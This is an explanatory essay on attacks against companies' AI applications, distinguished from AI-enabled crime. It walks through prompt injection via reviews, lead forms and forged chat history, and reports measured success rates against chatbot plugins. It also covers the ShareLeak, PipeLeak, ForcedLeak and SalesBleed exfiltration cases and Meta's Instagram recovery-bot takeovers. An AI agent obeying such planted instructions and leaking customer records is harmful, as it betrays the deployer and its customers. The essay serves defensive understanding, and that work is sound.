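# Attacks on the AI applications a company deploys, and how they differ from crime committed with AI

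## What an AI application is, and the two kinds of attack

An AI application is a working product built around an AI model. Examples include a shop's support chatbot and the system that takes orders at a drive-through restaurant. The model is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue any text it receives. The application also includes the company's instructions and data, the other software it connects to, and the screen where someone reads the answer. People often confuse the application with the model inside it. *Exploiting AI for Attacks* (Schröer, Pajola and colleagues, 2025) points out that even ChatGPT is a software system, with input processing, safety checks and output formatting around a model such as GPT-4.

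Up to three companies may be involved in a support bot. The deployer offers the bot to its customers, the model provider supplies the underlying model, and a chatbot vendor may sell the deployer a finished bot or a platform for building one. A small shop may deal only with the vendor and not know whose model the bot uses.

An attack on an AI application is a deliberate attempt to make an organisation's AI application leak, act or fail against the interests of its operator or users. In an AI-enabled attack, the attacker uses AI as a tool against any kind of target, so even a firm that has never bought any AI can lose money to one.

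### Target or tool

Cases differ in whether AI is the target and whether the attacker uses AI as a tool. Either can be true or false regardless of the other, so there are four combinations.

| | The attacker does not use AI | The attacker uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| **The target is an AI application** | Someone types messages into a shop's support bot until it gives away another customer's address | Someone has a language model write and try out hundreds of such messages |
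| **The target is something else** | A thief logs in to the shop's order database with a stolen password | A fraudster clones the finance director's voice and phones the accounts clerk to order a transfer |

Attacks on AI applications fill the top row and AI-enabled attacks fill the right-hand column, so attacks in the top right cell are both. A shop can end its exposure to attacks on AI applications by switching off its bot, but it would still be exposed to AI-enabled attacks because an attacker could use AI to target the clerk by phone.

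Schröer and colleagues use different names for the same distinction. In "Adversarial AI", AI is the target. An adversary looks for weaknesses specific to a given model and exploits them, as when a spammer misspells words to get a message past a spam filter. "Offensive AI" is the deliberate use of an AI model to violate the security or privacy of any target, which may be another AI. It includes tailored phishing emails and password guessing, and it predates today's chatbots. The earliest example they count is from 2008 and used machine learning to crack CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors. Neither term is limited to crime. A security team that tries to break its own company's chatbot is doing Adversarial AI, and if it uses a model to do so, it is also doing Offensive AI.

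Schröer and colleagues report that scholars and journalists confuse Adversarial AI with Offensive AI. Some writers treat the names as synonyms, some assume that Adversarial AI is always malicious, and some believe that Offensive AI has to use Adversarial AI. Schröer and colleagues noticed this while reviewing literature and talking to people in the field, and they cite one journal article and one VentureBeat piece in support. This evidence shows that the confusion exists but not how common it is. The confusion comes partly from the names, since "adversarial" and "offensive" mean nearly the same thing in everyday English.

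Adversarial AI in the strict sense covers attacks on the *model*. Schröer and colleagues place it inside a wider field, the security of AI *systems*, which also includes ordinary bugs in the surrounding software, such as a flaw they mention in TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library. An attacker who exploits such a bug can harm an AI application without sending the model any input. A customer whose address has leaked won't care which component leaked it, so a deployer has to worry about the wider field.

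### How NIST divides the field

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary Cybersecurity Framework that organisations use to plan their security work. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft from December 2025, applies that framework to AI and divides the subject into three "Focus Areas". "Secure" covers protecting the AI systems an organisation runs, along with their suppliers and the data they depend on. Its examples include customer service departments that use AI for the first contact with customers. "Thwart" covers withstanding attackers who use AI. "Defend" covers using AI for defence, for instance to sift thousands of security alerts for the few that matter.

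Secure and Thwart are also hard for different reasons, so a company could be very good at one and very bad at the other. Under Secure, Megas and colleagues describe AI systems as more opaque and less predictable than other software, with some weaknesses so deep in the model or its training data that they are difficult to fix even once found. Under Thwart, the difficulty is that attackers can work quickly and at scale, and that people with little skill can now easily join in.

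When NIST released the draft, it drew the three areas as overlapping circles, and Barbara Cuthill, one of the draft's authors, said that "ultimately every organization will have to deal with all three". She may well be right about the future, but that isn't true of every organisation yet, since she and her co-authors acknowledge that some don't use AI at all. Secure has little to offer those organisations, but Thwart still applies to them in full.

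NIST planned a fuller draft for 2026. It received more than 1,400 comments on the first one, and NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), prepared for a working session that April, kept the three areas but proposed dropping the priority level attached to each recommendation. Commenters disagreed over the stock phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which the drafters had used wherever AI seemed to change nothing. Encrypting a stored model, for example, is no different from encrypting any other stored file. Some commenters objected that language models bring problems, such as attacks through prompts, that go beyond standard controls. Others had urged NIST from the start to build on existing practice rather than invent a separate discipline for AI. NIST leaned towards saying only that it had identified no AI-specific considerations.

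In mid-November 2026 the project page still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments" and offered no newer draft. The page is now called NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, with SI standing for "super intelligence", because President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to use that term instead of AI (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). An "SI system" in NIST's recent publications therefore means an AI system. The profile still covers the same three areas.

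### One message through a shop's support bot

Suppose a shoe shop runs a support bot, and a logged-in customer asks where her order is and whether she can still return it. Her message passes through eight stages before she gets a reply, and an attacker can interfere at any of them. Security specialists divide the possible harm into three kinds. Confidentiality fails when someone reads information they shouldn't, integrity fails when someone alters data or makes the system behave wrongly, and availability fails when the system stops working for the people who need it.

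The first part is the *web page*, where the customer types into a chat box. The page sends her text to a server, together with a token that proves she has logged in. An attacker can type there too, or send requests straight to the server and bypass any limit that only the page enforces. A flood of long messages can reduce availability by making the bot very slow, and can run up the shop's bill with the model provider. A stolen token lets the attacker chat as somebody else, which is a loss of confidentiality, and the theft need not involve AI.

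The server puts the *system prompt*, the deployer's standing instructions, before the question it passes on. These might tell the model to be polite, accept returns for thirty days, and never discuss another customer's order. Customers don't see this text, but an attacker can try to coax the model into repeating it. That matters little if the text contains only public information, such as the returns policy, but leaking a password or an unannounced discount code would breach confidentiality. Someone who breaks into the vendor's platform could also rewrite the instructions, which would compromise the integrity of every later conversation.

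Next the server adds the *conversation history*. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the application has to resend the earlier turns each time. An attacker can therefore spread a manipulation over several messages that each look harmless. If the server accepts the history from the customer's browser and keeps no copy of its own, the attacker can also insert replies the bot never gave. The main risk here is to integrity, but a bug that attaches one customer's history to another customer's chat breaches confidentiality even without an attacker.

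To answer the question about returns, the application searches the shop's help pages, product descriptions and perhaps its customer reviews, and adds the best matches to the model's input as *retrieved documents*. This lets someone who never opens the chat influence it. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it into the chat, and indirect when the attacker plants it in material that the model will read. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) lists documents, tool results, support tickets and web pages as possible carriers. In the shoe shop, the carrier could be a review, and an innocent customer would trigger the attack by asking about sizes. The attack compromises integrity first, and then confidentiality if the planted text gets the model to pass on what the customer has said.

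The *model* then receives the instructions, history, documents and question as one long text. Labels mark which part came from whom, and model providers train their models to give the deployer's instructions more weight than a stranger's. But this is a learned tendency, and no mechanism inside the model strictly separates instructions from material it should only read. This weakness comes with the ability to understand language, and Schröer and colleagues note that older kinds of AI, such as a machine-learning spam detector, are immune to attacks of this sort.

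Jailbreaks take effect in the model as well. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to break its safety rules, for instance to produce dangerous instructions under the shop's logo. Schröer and colleagues consider it a mistake to equate jailbreaks with prompt injection, because an injection can steer a model without breaking any rule. Their own examples suggest that the difference can be small. In both, the attacker wants an email assistant to hand over earlier emails, but in the jailbreak example the system prompt forbids this and the attacker tells the model to forget its rules. Whether a leak counts as a jailbreak or an injection then depends partly on whether the deployer thought to write the rule down. Both attacks first compromise the integrity of the model's behaviour, and any leak follows from that.

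The model can't look up an order by itself. It writes a request in a fixed format, called a *tool call*, and ordinary software carries out the request. A tool is any function the model can call this way, such as finding an order or sending an email. An agent is an AI application that chooses and carries out actions through tools. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US security agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines an agent in nearly the same way, as at least one generative model plus the software that equips it with tools.

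How much damage an attack can do depends largely on the tools the application can use. A bot that can only read the help pages may mislead a customer or embarrass the shop, but it can do little else. If the bot can look up orders, an attacker who steers the model can ask for the order after his own, which puts confidentiality at risk. If it can change delivery addresses, he can redirect somebody's parcel, which compromises integrity. Attacks can also affect availability. Schröer and colleagues cite MathGPT, a mathematics chatbot that went out of service after it generated Python code containing infinite loops. NIST's catalogue of attacks has begun to give more attention to agents. The latest final edition came out in March 2025 (NIST, 2025). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) presented a draft of the next edition for comment in November. The draft has a new index just for attacks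 on agents, according to NIST (2026).

Before the order system answers, it should run an *authorisation check*, a test by ordinary software of whether this person may see this record or take this action. A sound check identifies the customer by the login token and ignores any name the model passes along, so even a model wholly under an attacker's control can't fetch another customer's order. Some shops might instead skip the check, give the tool access to every order, and rely on the system prompt to restrict what the model does with it. Confidentiality and integrity then depend on the model following the prompt. Even a sound check won't stop a planted review from getting the bot to cancel the customer's own order, because the customer is authorised to cancel it.

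The *displayed reply* comes last. The model turns the order record into a sentence or two, a guardrail (a filter or rule meant to stop harmful inputs, outputs or actions) may check the text, and the web page shows it. If the page treats the reply as code rather than plain text, an attacker who has influenced the reply can run code in the customer's browser or send her details elsewhere, which harms confidentiality. A false link or a wrong price in the reply harms integrity even if no code runs.

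A web developer from 2010 would recognise the stolen token, the missing check and the page that runs whatever it receives, but would not have seen a program follow instructions written in a shoe review.

### Errors and careless staff

An AI application can go wrong without being attacked. Megas and colleagues mention that AI can make mistakes, give confident wrong answers, leak sensitive data and be manipulated by attackers. Only the last requires an attacker. If the shoe shop's bot wrongly tells an honest customer that she has ninety days to return her shoes, the shop may be bound by that answer even though nobody attacked the bot.

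NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists attacks that target AI systems separately from harms that come from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. NIST, NSA and CISA draw a sharper distinction for agents. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's controls. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take those actions, so if an adversary did direct them, the incident was an attack.

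Errors and attacks are harder to tell apart in practice. A leaked address looks the same whether a bug or a planted review caused it, and the shop can tell the difference only if it has kept a record of what the model read. The remedies also overlap, since a sound authorisation check stops both accidental and deliberate leaks. This makes it reasonable for one department to handle both errors and attacks, but it doesn't justify counting them together when measuring how often attacks happen.

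Staff pasting secrets into outside chatbots is a separate problem. An employee who asks a public chatbot to tidy up a confidential customer list has sent that list to another company, perhaps in breach of a contract or of data protection law. But there is no attacker, and the employer's own AI application, if it has one, is not involved. The problem is most like emailing a spreadsheet to the wrong address, and the remedies are much the same: clear rules, approved software and some control over what data leaves the company. A deployer can learn very little about the risk to its support bot from a tally of "AI security incidents" that includes such cases.

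People who accept all of these distinctions still disagree about how much they should matter to a company, and the disagreement comes down to four views:

- AI applications need defences of their own, because a model can take instructions from text that anybody may have written.
- Most attacks on AI applications exploit ordinary software flaws, so ordinary security work, done properly, would stop most of them.
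- Criminals who use AI are the greater danger, because they threaten every firm, including those that run no AI.
- The two kinds of attack are merging, as attackers turn AI against AI applications and use a company's own agents as their tools.

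## The view that AI applications need defences of their own

The case for separate defences is easiest to see by comparison with SQL injection, an attack that website owners already know how to stop. SQL is the language most applications use to give commands to a database. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a command into a web form and the database runs it. David C is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises British organisations on security. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in December 2025, he called the comparison between the two attacks dangerous. Prompt injection looks like the same trick played on a language model, so people who have spent years securing websites tend to expect a similar cure.

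### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Suppose a shop's website lets visitors search by product name, and a careless programmer builds the database command by pasting the visitor's text between quotation marks in a line of SQL. A visitor who types a quotation mark closes the quotation early, and the database treats whatever follows as part of the command. The visitor may then be able to read or change the whole database.

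Parameterised queries fix this flaw. The application sends the command with a blank where the visitor's text will go, and sends the text separately. The database interprets the command before filling in the blank, so the text can only be a value to search for, whatever characters it contains. The programmer doesn't need to know what an attack looks like. David C notes that good remedies for other old flaws work on the same principle. Some ARM processors, for example, tag each area of memory with its purpose and enforce those distinctions.

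A language model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, with no separate slot for data. It predicts the next token from all the ones before. The labels that mark who wrote what are also tokens, and the model processes them in the same way. A training technique called the instruction hierarchy makes the model tend to favour the deployer's text, but an input unlike the training examples can overcome that tendency.

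It's hard to see how a provider could train a customer service model to ignore every instruction in its data. A customer who writes "please answer in Spanish" is giving an instruction that the shop wants the bot to follow. Unlike a database, the model has to judge whether each sentence is a legitimate instruction, based on what it means and who wrote it.

Filters have the same problem, because an attacker can rephrase a request in endless ways and a list of forbidden phrases will always miss some. David C describes filtering, training and marking the data as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. He thinks they can make attacks harder, but he tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. His main conclusion is that there is "a good chance" nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised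 queries fixed SQL injection. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if an organisation can't accept the remaining risk.

This argument is about models, but an AI application also contains ordinary software that can still block an action, and David C puts most of his hope there. He shows that a deployer has to plan for the model being fooled, whereas parameterised queries remove the need to plan for a database misreading a query.

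### How the attacks work

In *direct injection*, the attacker types instructions into the chat. Suppose the shoe shop's system prompt restricts the bot to discussing shoes. The attacker writes a message styled as an official update that gives the bot a new role. The application labels this message as the customer's text, and the model receives two contradictory sets of instructions. If it follows the attacker's, he can use a general-purpose model at the shop's expense or see the system prompt. Unless the bot has tools, the harm mostly ends there, because nobody else is in his chat.

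*Indirect injection*, as with the planted shoe review, can take effect after a delay. A crawler copies the review into the bot's store of reference text with the rest of the page, and days may pass before the bot retrieves it to answer a customer's question. The review keeps working until someone removes it, so a single post can affect everyone who asks about that shoe. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in his CV telling the recruiter's model to approve him.

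*Forged history* works on applications that keep the record of the conversation in the customer's browser. The attacker can insert an earlier turn in which the bot appears to agree to his request, so that the model only has to continue. He can also insert a message labelled as the deployer's, which gives his text the same rank as the system prompt. In an ordinary direct injection, he has to get the model to rank his text above that prompt. The train operator Eurostar's chatbot left its history unprotected.

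If the bot has tools, any of these attacks can turn it into a *confused deputy*, the long-standing computer security term for a program that has more authority than its user, who can trick it into using that authority on his behalf. The security company Tenable gave a simple example with a test booking agent it built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a platform for making agents. The testers asked the agent for the details of reservations 23 to 25, and it returned customers' credit card information for all three. A customer has no right to see those records, but the agent could read them all and showed them to anyone who asked.

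An authorisation check on each reservation would have stopped this, however easily the model was misled. Programmers normally deal with confused deputies this way, and David C agrees that the classical kind can be fixed. But he calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because no amount of work on the model itself will remove the weakness. He advises assuming that an attacker who can get text to the model has direct access to every tool it can call, and asking how much harm that could do. He also likes a rule from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which says that when a model reads text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A model that reads emails from strangers would then have only the tools that the shop would give a stranger.

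### Chatbot plugins on 10,000 websites

David C's argument is theoretical. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) measured whether the bots that small companies use have these weaknesses. They studied 17 chatbot plugins, which are ready-made add-ons that let someone with little technical skill put a bot on a website. Seven were made for WordPress, the most widely used system for building websites, and ten work on any site. The study left out larger platforms such as Zendesk and Intercom, which the researchers consider generally less prone to these problems, so the results are about small deployers and can't be assumed to hold for banks or airlines that use such platforms.

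To find the plugins in use, the researchers searched the August 2024 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for the traces that each plugin leaves in a page's code. They found 10,417 websites, including those of local governments, universities, charities and international airports. The same search of the April 2025 release found 17,474. Because a trace in the code doesn't guarantee a working bot, they also visited 200 of the sites and found 125 bots that answered questions, which suggests that about 6,500 of the 10,417 sites had live bots.

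They then installed each plugin on a test site and watched what it sent over the network. Eight of the 17, which together served about 8,000 of the websites, relied on the visitor's browser to send the conversation history and accepted whatever it sent. Seven of those eight also accepted a forged message labelled as a system instruction. None of the eight showed the site's owner any sign of the forgery.

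The researchers also tried forging messages on 300 live sites that used the most popular plugin. They tried only to get each bot to reveal its system prompt, and kept to their own temporary chat sessions. Asking directly worked on 1% of the sites. Asking after a forged message worked on 56% when the message was disguised as a system instruction and on 55% when it was disguised as an earlier reply from the bot. Altogether they extracted prompts from 219 bots. Most of these prompts had little value, since 76% were minor variations on public templates, but the test shows that forging works outside the laboratory.

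To test attacks with more harmful goals, they built a copy of a water bottle shop's bot and ran it with 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, trying each attack ten times per model. They varied the system prompt from a loose one, which just described a helpful sales agent, to strict ones that forbade unrelated tasks. Only the five OpenAI models accept new system messages mid-conversation, so the fairest comparison uses those. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

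| Attacker's goal and type of system prompt | Typed as the customer | Forged as the bot's earlier reply | Forged as a system instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the bot write computer code; loose prompt | 0% | 52% | 98% |
| Make the bot write computer code; strict prompt | 0% | 22% | 62% |
| Make the bot write computer code; strict prompt that names coding as forbidden | 0% | 0% | 24% |
| Make the bot reveal its system prompt; loose prompt | 12% | 34% | 54% |
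| Make the bot send staff a malicious link through a notification tool; loose prompt | 2% | 4% | 30% |
| Make the bot send staff a malicious link through a notification tool; strict prompt that names coding as forbidden | 2% | 36% | 60% |

The left-hand column shows that when the labels were accurate, the training OpenAI had given these models held up well against typed messages. The plugins removed that protection by letting attackers write the labels. Kaya and colleagues estimate that forging labels increased the attacker's chance of getting unintended behaviour three- to eightfold overall.

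The notification tool is more worrying. A stricter system prompt made the bot much less likely to write code for strangers, but it didn't protect the tool. The attack on the tool succeeded more often under the stricter prompt, though with five models and ten tries each, the size of that increase may not mean much. The attack worked on Google's three Gemini models without a faulty plugin. A message typed as an ordinary customer got them to send the malicious link on every attempt, under all three system prompts. The newest models tested date from 2025, so these percentages don't describe current models.

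Indirect injection was possible with nearly all the plugins. Fifteen of the 17 offered a crawler that copied the text of the owner's web pages for the bot to use, and none of the crawlers separated the owner's text from text written by visitors. To see how often this mattered, the researchers picked 100 online shops that used the most popular plugin. Of these, 36 displayed customer reviews on their product pages, and 13 had bots that could repeat details from the reviews when asked. An attacker could get text in front of the model at those 13 shops, but Kaya and colleagues planted nothing on the sites, and the study doesn't show that anybody else had. The researchers think the true number is higher, because they asked each bot at most five questions and several bots refused to discuss customers.

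Seven plugins made things worse by passing the copied text to the model as system messages, which gave a stranger's review the same authority as the deployer's instructions. Only one used the "tool" label, which model providers reserve for material that the model shouldn't obey. In the copied shop, the researchers wrote a product comment to make the bot search the web for a rival brand and show the results to an innocent customer. With the loose system prompt, the attack worked an average of 13% of the time across the 11 models when the comment arrived under the tool label, and 41% when the application attached it to the system prompt. With both the tool label and a strict prompt, the attack still worked roughly 5 to 10% of the time.

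Some of the more capable models did worst when the comment was attached to the system prompt. The attack worked on OpenAI's o4-mini ten times out of ten and on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 nine times, but never on the smaller GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 3.5. Kaya and colleagues suspect that the stronger models are better at following instructions, including the attacker's. This supports the view that the weakness is a new kind of problem, since with most software flaws one wouldn't expect a product to be easier to attack because it is better at its job.

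In mid-2024, when the study began, most of these bots could only produce text. The most popular plugin added tools in February 2025, and 144 of its bots had at least one switched on by April. Forty-two of them used tools that their sites' owners had written, and leaked descriptions suggest these included order lookups, password recovery and access to databases. The researchers didn't test these tools, since doing so could have changed real customers' records.

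The makers' responses show that the forged history is easier to fix than the reviews. Kaya and colleagues told all eight makers about the forged history in October 2024. By December the maker of the most popular plugin had moved the history to its own servers, which solved the problem for about half of the 8,000 sites. The maker of the second most popular decided only to log a warning, because some of its customers' setups rely on editing messages. The researchers also told both companies about the reviews, and neither did anything. Forged history is only partly a new problem, because web developers routinely keep records on a server and have long been taught to check data that comes back from a browser. Reviews are harder to fix because customers want to ask the bot about them, and the model has to read them to answer.

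### Injection through a public form

An authorisation check doesn't help much when the attacker's text reaches an agent working for an employee who is allowed to do what the attacker wants. In two disclosures on 15 April 2026, the start-up Capsule Security showed this happening through the kind of web form that companies offer to the public.

Capsule called the first one ShareLeak. It affected agents made with Copilot Studio that processed forms from SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents and data within a company. According to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026), an attacker entered text that imitated a system instruction into an ordinary form field, such as the comments field. The agent combined this text with its real instructions and obeyed it, looking up customers' names, addresses and phone numbers in the company's SharePoint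 lists and emailing them to the attacker.

Two existing safeguards failed in Capsule's test. Microsoft's safety mechanism flagged the request as suspicious, but the data left anyway. The software that monitors for confidential data leaving the company didn't react, because the email went out through Outlook in the normal, permitted way (VentureBeat, *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway*, 2026). Capsule found the flaw on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft confirmed it on 5 December and patched it on 15 January.

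Microsoft also gave the flaw a CVE number, an entry in the public catalogue of known software flaws, and rated its severity 7.5 out of 10. Capsule called this "highly unusual" for a prompt injection in a platform for building agents. But a deployer who read the entry would have learned little. MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official record, went up on 22 January, almost three months before Capsule published its account. The description reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), a Spanish government listing, mentions neither prompts nor forms. The listing files the flaw under "Command Injection", an older category, though David C says prompt injection doesn't belong in that family.

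The second disclosure, PipeLeak, concerned Agentforce, the agent platform from Salesforce, whose software many companies use to keep records of customers and sales. A company can put a form on its website for potential customers, and each submission becomes a "lead" in the sales records. The attacker writes instructions into the form. When an employee later asks the agent to look at the new lead, the agent emails out other leads' details without the employee seeing any sign of it. Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, said the tests never reached a limit on how much data the agent would send.

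Salesforce described the leak as "configuration-specific" and recommended having a person approve the agent's actions. Paz objected that an agent that needs approval for every operation is "not really an agent". His objection is reasonable, although Salesforce could answer that only outgoing emails need approval. According to Claw Times, a small news site, Salesforce later said it had fixed the problem and made human confirmation the default for email.

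One attack before PipeLeak and one after it used the same form. In July 2025, Noma Security found an attack on Agentforce through public lead forms, which it named ForcedLeak (The Hacker News, 2025). Salesforce responded by restricting the web addresses agents could send data to, and PipeLeak got around that by using email. Zenity Labs then found a third attack, SalesBleed, which *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) described in September. SalesBleed avoided the address restriction by sending data out through DNS, the system computers use to look up where a website is. Zenity told Salesforce in June, and Salesforce completed its fix on 18 August.

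All three attacks began with text submitted through the form, and the fixes to ForcedLeak and SalesBleed each blocked a way for data to leave, as one would expect from David C's argument. A lead form has to accept text from strangers, and an agent that reviews leads has to read it. Salesforce can't block that text without making the agent useless for the task, so it can only keep looking for ways data could leave and blocking them. David C's preferred rule would have stopped all three attacks by taking away the agent's access to other customers' records while it read a stranger's text. But the agent then couldn't compare a new lead with existing customers, which is presumably part of why companies want one.

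Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in Microsoft's AI products too. In 2025 Zenity Labs got a Copilot Studio agent to email customer data to an attacker, and Microsoft issued a fix within two months. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* reports that the fix seemed to consist mainly of a filter that recognised Zenity's particular attack text. In June 2025 Microsoft also patched EchoLeak, a flaw in its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December, describes three new ways to steal data from the same assistant by sending an email, none of which requires the victim to click on anything. That assistant serves a company's own staff, so a customer-facing bot wouldn't have exactly the same flaw, but the bot has to read outsiders' text for the same reasons.

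### Demonstrations and real attacks

One reason for scepticism is that researchers carried out every one of these data leaks on test systems, and most of them work for companies that sell protection against such leaks. Capsule announced $7 million in funding on the day of its disclosures. *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), an article by the independent Microsoft specialists at Office 365 for IT Pros, expresses an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports because so many are overhyped, but it found Zenity's work on Copilot Studio "sobering".

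The official assessments of ShareLeak support the sceptic. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) shows that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation of the flaw. It also lists a score of 0.0013 on a standard scale, which means an estimated chance of about one in 800 that attackers will use the flaw within the next 30 days. *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*, an entry in the AI incident database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), classifies the two April disclosures as an incident and states that the flaws "were exploited in practice". But the entry labels that text as AI-generated, and the press reports describe only Capsule's own tests. Attack counts taken from such a database will therefore include some demonstrations.

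The demonstrations don't show how often criminals attack AI applications, but they are good evidence that the flaws exist and that fixes for them don't last, since a test system running the real product fails in the same way as a customer's. The view that AI applications need their own defences relies mainly on those two claims. Not all of the evidence comes from people with something to sell, either. Kaya and colleagues are university researchers, and Microsoft is unlikely to have published a severe flaw in its own product to promote Capsule.

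There is also some evidence that these attacks are used outside the laboratory. In a study of attempts to make AI assistants give biased recommendations, Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. Kaya and colleagues mention that the most popular plugin's new default instructions explicitly forbid coding, and think users had probably reported strangers abusing their bots to write code. These cases are much milder than stealing a customer database. They amount to pushy marketing and free use of somebody else's model, and the companies in Microsoft's study targeted people's assistants rather than shops' support bots.

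Serious attacks may have happened without anyone noticing. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* that faults in conventional software usually have clear symptoms, whereas an attack on a language model often shows up only as behaviour that is wrong in context. An email sent by an agent through the approved route looks like any other email. Of the 15 plugins that fed visitors' text to the model, only two showed the site's owner which text the bot had retrieved, so most owners could not have traced a bad answer to a planted review. The lack of reported thefts is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be for an ordinary database. It is still some evidence, because criminals who steal customer data usually try to sell it or demand a ransom, and the victim then finds out.

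SQL injection also took years to become a serious problem. David C recalls that researchers first described it in the 1990s and that attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites used databases and few owners had protected them. Prompt injection got its name in 2022. If it followed the same course, the worst years would still be ahead, although a single precedent is weak evidence for when attacks will peak.

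## The view that most attacks exploit ordinary software flaws

People who think most attacks exploit ordinary software flaws point out that a model can't hand over an account or pay a refund unless other software carries out its request. They can agree with David C that prompt injection may never be fully fixed, and still argue that a successful injection does little harm unless someone has also left out a check that programmers have known how to write for decades.

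A thought experiment can help show whether this view is right about a particular attack. Suppose a plain web form replaced the model, taking the same information and having the same access to the company's systems, but unable to understand language. The flaw is ordinary if the attack would still work, but it came with the model if the attack needs something to read the attacker's words and follow them. Some cases are mixed, for instance when the flaw is an old kind but the programmers probably wouldn't have made it without the model.

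### The Instagram takeovers

The best evidence for this view comes from Instagram, where attackers took over thousands of accounts in the spring of 2026. In March, Instagram's owner, Meta, had announced an AI support assistant for all Facebook and Instagram accounts. The assistant could reset passwords, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, which first reported the takeovers.

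Meta had a real problem with account recovery. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, quotes another blog calling Instagram's human support "notoriously poor", with some people spending weeks trying to get back into a locked account. Meta says its automated agents raised by 30% the number of people in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts in 2025.

The attack took a few minutes of chat. According to a news report quoted in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (Schneier, 2026), a video shows the attacker using a VPN, which disguises a user's location, to appear close to the account owner's home and avoid triggering Instagram's automatic protections. He then asked the assistant to add a new email address to the account. The assistant sent a code to that address, he typed the code back, and a button appeared that let him choose a new password. The code could not establish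 that he owned the account, because it showed only that he could read mail sent to the address he had just supplied.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to the attorney general of Nebraska, attributes the incident to a bug in High Touch Support, the account recovery system the assistant belonged to. The system could email a password reset link on request. It should have checked that the email address in the request matched the one on the account, but because of the bug it sent the link even when they differed.

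Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, protected the people who had switched it on, because an attacker who reset their password still couldn't log in. The hackers who released a video of the method said it failed against every account with this protection. According to Krebs on Security, even a code sent by text message, the weakest kind Instagram offers, would probably have stopped the attack.

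Meta also had to notify the state of Maine, and its entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine. The entry dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, which averages about 460 accounts a day over 44 days. The pace probably varied a lot, because instructions began to circulate widely on Telegram only on 31 May. But some people knew of the flaw much earlier. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that 404 Media had seen Telegram messages suggesting that the flaw was several months old. Meta discovered the attacks on the same day that the instructions spread. Unless nearly all the takeovers happened at the end, its monitoring had missed hundreds of them a day for weeks.

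The *New York Times* article *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) reports a higher figure. It cites internal Meta documents that list about 34,000 affected accounts, of which hackers breached 20,000. The two figures are compatible because Meta's notices count only people whose password somebody had reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose account an outsider had probably entered. The other 14,000 or so accounts presumably failed at least one of those conditions. If two-factor authentication protected all of them, it saved about 40% of the accounts that the hackers targeted, but neither Meta's letter nor the *Times* explains the gap.

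Even 20,225 may be slightly too high. Meta calls its count for Nebraska, 37 people, an upper bound because some of the logins may have come from the accounts' real owners, and it presumably counted the same way everywhere. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026), however, reports that Meta had notified "at least" 20,225 people of a compromise.

The attack harmed its victims, though how much is hard to measure. More than 3,500 accounts lost their usernames, according to Isaac and Tan. Short usernames sell for a lot of money, and the hackers claimed to have taken some worth more than half a million dollars. They also used the account of a senior US Space Force official to post pro-Iranian messages. Many reports include the Obama White House account among those hacked this way. Meta confirmed that hack but disputed that it involved this method, according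 to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. The attackers could also have read private messages, and Meta says it doesn't know what they looked at.

Meta repaired only the software around the model. On 31 May it disabled the tool, removed the faulty code and cancelled every reset link the code had produced. It added an extra identity check to the affected accounts and told their owners to choose new passwords. It also promised not to bring the tool back until the system compared any email address with the account's existing information before starting a reset. The internal documents show that Meta changed little else. It left its other AI support products running, but paused an experimental chat for people who had forgotten their Instagram password.

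### Whether to blame the bug or the decision to automate

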